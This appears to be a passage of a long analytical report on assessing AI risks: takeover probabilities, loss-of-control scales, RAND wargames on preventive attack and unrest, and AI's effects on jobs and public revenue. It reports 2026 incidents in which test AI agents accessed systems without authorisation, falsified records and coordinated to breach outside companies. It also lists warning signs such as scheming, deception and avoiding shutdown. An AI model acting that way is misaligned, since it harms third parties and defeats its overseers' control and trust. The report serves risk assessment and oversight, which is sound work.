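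Her account identifies the abilities that assessors should watch, but the percentage is hard to use. Nobody has defined a unit for measuring distance to a takeover, and two data points six months apart don't establish a trend. Agents could become much better at cooperating without acquiring a goal that outlasts their task.

### Arguing about probability without a record

Christiano gives the best-known recent estimate. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems would make the decisions that matter on Earth, as people do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to go quite that fast, but he still considers it exceptionally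 high with realistic policies. He thinks the risk of a takeover within the next three years is high. In 2023, he introduced his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* as "a little bit on the crazier end".

Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if developers take the fastest path, so an assessor also needs the probability of that path and the risk on slower ones. If, for example, the probability is 20% and the risk on any other path is 5%, the overall risk is 20% × 50% + 80% × 5%, or 14%. Christiano estimates neither of these inputs. He says that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events can supply a probability, and that any number, including his own, is a subjective opinion.

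Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. Sanger and Volz reported his estimate in September and added that it is impossible to know whether it is right. They also reported that others dismissed such fears. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, described an Anthropic employee's public resignation and warnings as a coordinated media operation to scare people. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears.

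Those replies came two months before Christiano's lectures, and they concern the motives of people who give warnings without identifying a false step in the argument. Sceptics can make a better case by pointing out that developers gave the agents difficult or impossible tasks, removed normal safeguards and did not supervise them closely. On that view, the break-ins were likely whether or not a takeover is a serious danger, so they should barely change the estimate of that danger.

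Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much depends on this point:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incidents if takeover is a real danger / chance of the incidents if it is not)

Suppose two people each start with a 5% estimate that AI is on course for a takeover, and both think the incidents were 90% likely if it is. If the first thinks they were 50% likely otherwise, that person's estimate rises to about 9%. If the second thinks they were only 10% likely otherwise, that person's estimate rises to 32%. They accept the same facts about July but disagree about how likely the incidents were if AI is not on course for a takeover.

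The absence of an AI takeover so far is weak evidence about how likely one is. A year without one is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any yearly probability up to 95%. Earlier years add little evidence because AI agents were much weaker then. Assessors also cannot estimate the probability of a takeover from the number of small incidents. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes strike from the number of small ones because they know how the two are related. No one has found such a relationship for AI, and there may not be one if a takeover requires abilities or goals that small incidents do not.

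### Warning signs and degrees of severity

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. They list seven indicators to look for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people, including by coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction
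- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of a goal that fitted training but does harm elsewhere
- gradual loss of safe behaviour while a system is in use

The warning levels range from 0, when nobody has observed any of these signs, to 5, when control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in ordinary use, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

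The July attack does not fit this scale neatly because each level combines where an incident happens with how serious it is. The attack began in a controlled test, which points to level 1. But it also involved unauthorised access, falsified records and coordination between agents, and it harmed an outside company, which points to level 4. An assessor would learn more by recording location and severity separately, since some of the most capable agents now run inside AI companies before anyone else can use them.

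Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, classify loss-of-control events by their severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps requiring great resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. They do not estimate how likely any of these is. They also leave out takeovers in which people survive but lose power, which are much of what Christiano is worried about, because they consider human disempowerment too uncertain to classify.

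Whether the 2026 incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. A US Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote would include any AI system that breaks its operators' rules or exceeds its intended scope, which clearly covers the July attack. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the attack because OpenAI stopped the agents. Two agencies could therefore agree about every event and still report very different likelihoods of "loss of control".

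### Which estimates should change now

Estimates of the likelihood of small events should rise sharply. If the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches count as two independent events in one year, and the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one more in the next year is about 86%. Counting Anthropic's three incidents separately raises it to 98%. Companies have since tightened their controls, which should lower the rate. But agents are becoming more capable, and there were probably more cases than we know of, since at least two victims had not noticed anything.

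| Degree | Evidence by November 2026 | What an assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | At least four organisations breached during tests | Treat another case within a year as very likely |
| Bounded loss of control | No known case, but agents cooperated in large numbers and went unstopped for days | Raise the estimate moderately and plan for a specific scenario |
| Strict loss of control, or a permanent takeover | Arguments, expert opinion and partial warning signs | Use a wide range, and do not calculate it from the number of small incidents |

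A useful scenario for bounded loss of control is a hidden group of agents that works inside a company for months and disrupts its customers' systems when staff try to remove it. The July attack makes parts of this scenario more believable, but the agents did not hide from people for long or resist being shut down. Evidence of either behaviour, especially with normal safeguards in place, would justify raising the scenario's estimated probability much further. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether agents in such incidents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

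An assessor can defend a probability of permanent takeover far below Christiano's or close to it, depending on how they judge the four steps. Some precautions are worthwhile at any of these probabilities because they also prevent small incidents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but was not running them on those tests.

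## War and unrest: RAND's exercises on advanced AI

Unlike an AI-assisted epidemic or bank attack, a war over AI doesn't require a capable AI system. A government that expects a rival to build superhuman AI and gain a lasting advantage from it has a reason to attack or sabotage the rival's AI projects before they succeed, which strategists call preventive attack. The risk of war could therefore rise years before superhuman AI exists, and even if nobody ever builds it.

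Researchers at RAND have written much of the analysis of this danger. They also run simulated crises in which players advise the US president. In one, China exploits American anger about AI to cause unrest.

### Strike now or wait

Suppose country A's leaders think there is a 50% chance that country B will build superhuman AI first. They expect to lose 10 points a year, on some scale of wealth and security, for as long as B stays ahead. They think an attack on B's data centres has a 60% chance of stopping the project for good, and that retaliation would cost them 50 points. By their own reckoning, attacking is better than waiting if

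chance that B succeeds × chance that the attack works × yearly loss × years the advantage lasts > cost of attacking

If they expect the advantage to last two years, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 × 2, or 6 points, so they wait. If they expect 30 years, it is 90 points, so they attack. The threshold is about 17 years, or about eight if the yearly loss is 20 points instead of 10. An attack that only delays B is much less attractive, unless A can use the time to catch up.

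These numbers represent what A's leaders believe, which may be largely unrelated to what AI can do. An assessor who applies the weighted average to this risk should therefore define *p* as the probability that leaders expect a rival to gain a decisive lead. Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, so two governments could read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages from advanced AI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever is first, according to the newsletter Import AI. They still consider the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly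 on AGI than to prevent someone else's. One possible reason is that a state with AGI may expect to win easily.

### How large and lasting the advantage might be

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global risks, described five problems to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony, Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd:

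- *Wonder weapons*: AGI suddenly gives one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack that disables the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind.
- *Systemic shifts*: armed forces adopt AGI widely, which changes the balance of power, for example by making hidden forces easier to find.
- *Empowered nonexperts*: AI coaches untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- *Artificial entities*: an AI system acts independently in the world, possibly beyond human control.
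- *Instability*: the race for AGI causes the conflict that each side hoped to deter.

A wonder weapon would make the strongest case for striking early. But Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it, which suggests that a lead in research alone may not last. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a country with AGI would gain wealth or power only after applying it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost.

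The political scientist James Fearon goes further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), arguing that AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, in an operation that nobody can test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move launchers unpredictably and disconnect important systems from networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port. A country far ahead in AI therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction.

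*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much darker conclusion with a mathematical model. In its version of a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is a fixed cost. With *π* at 50% and *I* at 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the required prize from 120 to 1,020. The prospect of a more terrible war makes both sides more cautious. In the model's AGI race, by contrast, the threshold for deploying AGI doesn't depend on *D* at all, because the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser can't retaliate.

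Fearon disputes that assumption. If the loser still has nuclear missiles on submarines, it can retaliate, so the damage has to be counted after all. The loss of 50 points in the earlier example is also far too low for nuclear powers. A 5% chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 5,000 points would add an expected loss of 250 points, and even a 30-year advantage would no longer justify an attack.

Leaders may not see it that way. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close AGI is. A false belief that a rival will soon be able to neutralise one's nuclear forces could start a war. But he adds that China's leaders may be content to let American companies develop AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use, in which case they would rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them.

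The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period in which neither side knows how close the other is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that haste leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a fast race need not be open. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report.

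### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. Under their scheme, each great power expects its rivals to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, so none of them attempts one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

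A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage a model's training, and after that openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes and wider hostilities would be the last steps, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think strikes are probably unnecessary. They argue that this situation already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and very hard to protect. A large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one. Rivals also have a reason to act whether or not the developer can control its AI, since the AI would threaten them in either case.

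The lower steps of this ladder have some historical support. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, but the Stuxnet computer program did sabotage Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment. Covert sabotage therefore seems a more likely response to a rival's AI project than open attack, at least when the rival is strong.

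But covert sabotage is poorly suited to deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A victim may not realise it has been attacked, or may blame a rival for its own mistake. Nuclear powers can also recognise a missile launch, but they have not agreed on which training runs count as a bid for dominance. The proposal includes inspections, which could help, as well as clear warnings about what each side would do and data centres far from cities.

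*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat against them would depend entirely on missiles, and that this would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a system of threats altogether and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

Data centres are vulnerable to missiles and drones. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks interrupted banking and payments. The attacks were part of a wider war, not an attempt to stop AGI, but the AI race could make such wars more likely. *Superintelligence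 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would increase the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into war, and Mueller notes that in such a war each side might attack the other's AI industry.

### Preparing to survive the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The government would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. On a RAND (2026) podcast, they compared the transition to taking a boat down unmapped rapids, where staying afloat is a large part of success.

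The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it without having to respond at once. In the 1950s the superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons. By the late 1960s enough weapons could survive a first strike that leaders could wait in a crisis. Resilience likewise favors waiting over striking. If it cuts the chance that A's attack succeeds from 60% to 20%, A would have to expect B's advantage to last 50 years, instead of 17, before attacking made sense.

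The two strategies are opposed on whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want formal understandings that nobody will fortify them, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be more resilient. Both sides draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles but left their cities exposed. A data centre could resemble a city, because it serves banks and hospitals, or a missile, because it might be used to develop the weapon a rival fears.

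If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed country can survive its rival's lead in AI, resilience is the safer policy because it requires no agreement about which projects to attack. If he is wrong, a country whose rival has a well-protected AI project could be forced to choose between surrendering and launching missiles.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises investigate how officials might make such choices. In each one, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis (RAND). Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so about 13 people play at a time. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

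*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to the logic of preventive attack. Players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government help. Over six runs, players who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

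This fits the idea that beliefs about the advantage drive decisions but doesn't prove it, since people who already favour confrontation may be quicker to believe in a decisive advantage. RAND could test the idea by randomly giving half the groups an intelligence briefing that predicts a 20-year lead and the other half one that predicts a six-month lead.

In other scenarios, the threat doesn't come from a rival state. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Players in Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, asked for better biological surveillance and early warning.

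### Seven games about unrest

Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games about unrest inside the United States. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and jobs lost to AI. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

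RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players had trouble working out who was responsible because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack overlapped. The players also struggled to reach decisions in time. It reports that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too slow or too weak, and that state and local officials could face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The United States and its allies also lacked good arrangements for identifying an attacker and responding together.

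Players thought hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, supported by retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from AI companies. It also recommends naming a lead agency for campaigns that cross state boundaries and agreeing in advance how to respond to each level of attack.

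Very little in this scenario requires AGI. A foreign government can already spread false stories about a data centre, and saboteurs can already attack one. An assessor should therefore not multiply the whole risk by the probability that human-level AI exists. More capable AI could make the campaign faster and more persuasive, and job losses could give it a larger audience.

### What a game can measure

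All seven games included a Chinese campaign because the designers wrote one into the scenario, so its presence in every game is no evidence about whether China would launch one. The games also did not include a real public, so the finding about distrust is the players' opinion. Pollsters or experimenters would have to test it on actual voters.

The findings about authority are stronger because people can check them outside the game. If players can't agree which agency should lead, a lawyer can look up who has the legal power. If they take too long to identify an attacker, RAND can compare their performance with that of real investigators. These findings help an assessor judge vulnerability and the capacity to cope, and therefore how severe an attack would be, but they don't help much in judging how likely one is.

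Repeating a game makes its results more reliable only if the designers vary it in a planned way. A January 2026 workshop paper from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026) argues that wargames can build knowledge about which courses of action work if their designers follow the scientific method, but few have done so. RAND's note-takers used a standard template, which makes runs easier to compare, but a mixed group of players in a two-hour session may behave very differently from a real cabinet under pressure for weeks.

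The choice of scenarios also deserves scrutiny. RAND paid for the unrest games itself. Its wider AGI programme has received gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on AI risk. RAND says donors do not influence its findings, but their interests can still affect which questions researchers have the money to study.

### What military and intelligence assessors could revise

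| Risk | Main evidence | Reasonable revision |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on data centres in a war with other causes | Iran's strikes in March 2026 | Raise the likelihood now |
| Covert sabotage of a rival's AI projects | Stuxnet and the vulnerability of AI projects | Rate it as more likely than open attack |
| Preventive war between major powers over AI | Arguments, Cold War cases and the Two Moonshots game | Keep the estimate low, but track leaders' beliefs |
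| A foreign campaign that exploits anger about AI | Seven games that exposed gaps in the response | Raise the severity, and use intelligence to set the likelihood |

To assess the risk of preventive war, an assessor could estimate separately how likely leaders are to believe that a rival has a decisive lead and how likely they are to attack if they do. If there were a 20% chance that a major power's leaders would come to believe this within five years, and a 5% chance that they would then attack, the overall risk would be 1%. If new intelligence raised the chance of that belief to 60%, the risk would triple to 3%, even if no AI system had improved. Signs that the belief was becoming more likely might include official statements about permanent dominance, sudden secrecy about AI research or orders to disperse data centres.

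At least one allied government has begun to examine such scenarios. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which calls its findings preliminary, urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately because they are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. In the United States, Mitre told senators that the Defense Department would have to consider advanced AI in its National Defense Strategy, and suggested using his five problems as a checklist.

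CNAS wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials would learn what evidence they would need before acting, and might discover that no available option would work. But if Chinese officials heard about the exercise, they could take it as a sign that an attack was likely and protect or hide their projects, which would make those projects look more threatening. CNAS also recommends talking to China directly about AGI. The two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI, which could let each side correct false beliefs about the other's progress before acting on them.

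## Jobs, public revenue and the concentration of power

The players in RAND's unrest games had to imagine Americans angry about jobs lost to AI. Economists still disagree about whether AI has eliminated many jobs. Large job losses would affect more than unemployment, because governments raise most of their revenue from people who earn wages and spend them, and people have political influence partly because governments and companies need their work.

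### A 19% gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many American firms. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how far a language model could automate their tasks.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

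The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs did not rise. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

A gap of this kind can exaggerate the number of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and five move from the exposed occupations to the others. The groups now number 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10%, though everyone still has a job. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%.

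Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations at the start. An 11% fall in the number of young workers in those occupations is therefore at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Over the same period, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

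Jobs that AI can partly do are often jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings for AI exposure and for remote work. They argue that remote work makes junior staff less attractive to hire, because they are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues. In one study they cite, engineers who worked near their colleagues received 18% more feedback.

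Lambert and Schindler compare changes in hiring across occupations before and after AI and remote work spread. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they test AI exposure alone, a large difference in exposure predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Remote work alone predicts a similar fall. When they test both together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

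The timing of the decline in junior hiring also counts against AI as the cause. The decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* reports that just 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. Few employers could have replaced their trainees with it by then.

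Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, and the early part of their decline only returned them to their old position by late 2022. They then fell roughly another 17 points relative to the least exposed jobs. The decline also continued long after the shift to remote work, and controlling for remote work shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from about 18 points to 15. The economists still find an effect of AI when they apply Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, so the dispute is probably more about the data than the statistics. Even among jobs that are hard to do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher, as it is for bank tellers and receptionists.

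Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about nine points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may be hurting young graduates. Or AI may be best at replacing what people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only two, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a national Census survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. An assessor should treat the 19% as a warning about entry-level office jobs rather than a count of jobs lost to AI. AI probably explains some of the 19%, particularly the widening since mid-2025.

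### The graduates of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, measure unemployment directly, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. They study people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer students. Unemployment in this group rises by nearly two percentage points every summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compare June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They also compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree.

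The unemployment rate among recent graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, according to reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. It ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% in earlier summers since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on*. Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase compared with either group. The result was the same when they included graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, which raises the rate by almost two points. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

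This result is compatible with the payroll gap, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a shop manager counts as employed. It also can't rule out a small effect. If the rate varies by a point and a half from one summer to another, an extra half point due to AI would be hard to see.

| Study | What it compares | Main result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers' employment in more and less exposed jobs at the same firms | A 19% gap, with total employment up 6% | Changes at firms outside the sample |
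| Lambert and Schindler | The junior share of new hires and job advertisements | AI's effect shrinks once remote work is included | A fall in hiring that hits juniors and seniors equally |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduate unemployment across summers and groups | No significant rise in 2026 | Graduates who take worse jobs or go back to study |

Each study design can miss some effects, but at least one would probably detect mass displacement. If AI had put a tenth of American office workers out of work, total employment would have fallen in the payroll data and unemployment would have risen in the government survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on overall employment. The simplest explanation is that mass displacement had not happened by the summer of 2026.

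That is evidence against some early warnings. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that American unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, according to Jacobs in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US*. More than a year later there was no sign of such a rise, though his prediction runs to 2030.

### Why past automation may be a poor guide

Economists have good reasons to expect jobs to survive ordinary automation. When a machine takes over a task, the product becomes cheaper, customers buy more of it, and people move to tasks the machine can't do. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people stayed employed and wages rose after earlier waves of technology because human ability is general. Human-level AI would also be general, so it could do nearly all the cognitive work that displaced people might otherwise move to.

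Employment figures might give little warning of job losses from AI. A firm may keep all its accountants even if AI can do nine-tenths of their tasks, because the last tenth still requires a person and cheaper accounts attract more clients. Once AI can do the last tenth too, the firm has no reason to keep them. Economists would therefore expect years of stable employment whether AI stops at nine-tenths or is about to go further.

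Wages would then depend on the price of AI. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $10, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than $10 for it. If computing costs fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues project, the same hour would cost about 60 cents two years later. People could still find work while computing power was scarce, because its owners would use it for the most profitable tasks and leave other tasks to people. Some jobs would also survive because people want a human nurse or priest, or because robots remain clumsy.

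Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model these possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), treating work as tasks of varying complexity and assuming that machines gradually master harder ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human ability has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates demand for their labor. The dispute is therefore about whether tasks too complex for machines will run out, which employment data can't settle while plenty of them remain.

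### A smaller share of income for labour

National income goes either to labour, mainly as wages, or to capital, as profits, interest and rent. Governments usually tax wages more heavily than capital income. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, tax revenue can fall even if the economy doesn't shrink.

Suppose national income is 100, the government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, and labour's share starts at 60%. (The tax rates are invented.)

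| | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 40% | Labour's share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 21 | 16.5 |
| Growth needed to bring revenue back to 24 | None | 14% | 45% |
| Or capital tax rate needed | 15% | 20% | 23% |

A fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 40% costs the government an eighth of its revenue. Fast growth or a moderate increase in the tax on capital could make up for the loss, so the problem would be manageable in a closed economy.

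Most countries, however, would buy much of their AI from abroad. If the 20 points of lost wages go to a foreign company that pays no tax in the country, revenue falls by a quarter, to 18, and raising the domestic tax on capital recovers little of the loss. Spending would also rise, since replacing half of the lost wages with benefits would cost 10 points, more than three times the revenue lost in the closed economy. A finance ministry that modelled only tax receipts would miss most of the damage to its budget.

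Official forecasts have mostly treated AI as a modest benefit. In its February 2026 projections, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included generative AI as a source of faster productivity growth and expected unemployment to fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2032. It projected that output in 2036 would be 1% higher than without AI, as Fortune (2026) reports. In the example, a 1% gain in output would recover only 0.2 of the three points lost when labour's share falls to 40%. The CBO's figures are a reasonable baseline for AI that resembles earlier software, but Congress also needs an estimate of what would happen if AI reached human level.

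*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works out how different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to capital would affect US federal debt. Its four scenarios range from broad productivity gains to major and permanent job displacement, according to Columbia Gorge News. The Congressional Budget Office's baseline already has federal debt rising from 101% of national output to 175% by 2056.

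Among official bodies, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has come closest to this kind of analysis. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026) examines how AI might affect tax receipts and labour's share of income, as part of its work on long-term revenue pressures. Other budget offices could do the same with little effort, using their own tax rates and an estimate of how much AI income would go abroad.

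### When states no longer need people

In March 1920 nationalist troops seized Berlin and installed a new government. Civil servants refused to carry out its orders, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. The strikers had power because Germany could not function without them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of power without a coup, and without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human workers, taxpayers, officials, soldiers and artists, who can withdraw their cooperation. If AI replaces these people, leaders have less need to keep the population healthy, educated and content.

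Competition could produce this outcome without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps people in jobs AI can do better loses customers to one that replaces them, and a country that keeps slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. The effects reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying and media, which influence the laws that might have restrained them. In the revenue example, wages provide 75% of the government's income when labour's share is 60%, but only 18% when labour's share is 10%. In the second case, the government has more reason to please the owners of data centres than its wage-earners. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent, because they would need influence to regain it.

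One objection is that many people who don't work still have political power. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. But pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

Oil-rich states are a better comparison, because their governments can live on resource income instead of taxing their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia levies no income tax on wages and holds no national elections. Norway, though, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one of the world's most stable. Its record suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's dependence on taxpayers. But Norway still relies on its citizens to run its ministries and army, and human-level AI could end that dependence too.

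Another reply is that AI could strengthen ordinary people. Everyone could have an AI adviser that reads legislation, spots corruption and helps organise voters. This would help if people controlled their own systems and those systems were about as capable as the ones governments and companies used. It would help much less if only a few organisations had access to the best models.

The argument explains how one of people's protections would weaken better than it forecasts what would follow. Elections, courts and property rights might still hold, and Kulveit and colleagues can't say how much institutions must depend on people for that dependence to protect them. The probability is therefore very hard to estimate, but assessors can track parts of the process, such as the share of public revenue that comes from wages.

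### Seizing power with AI

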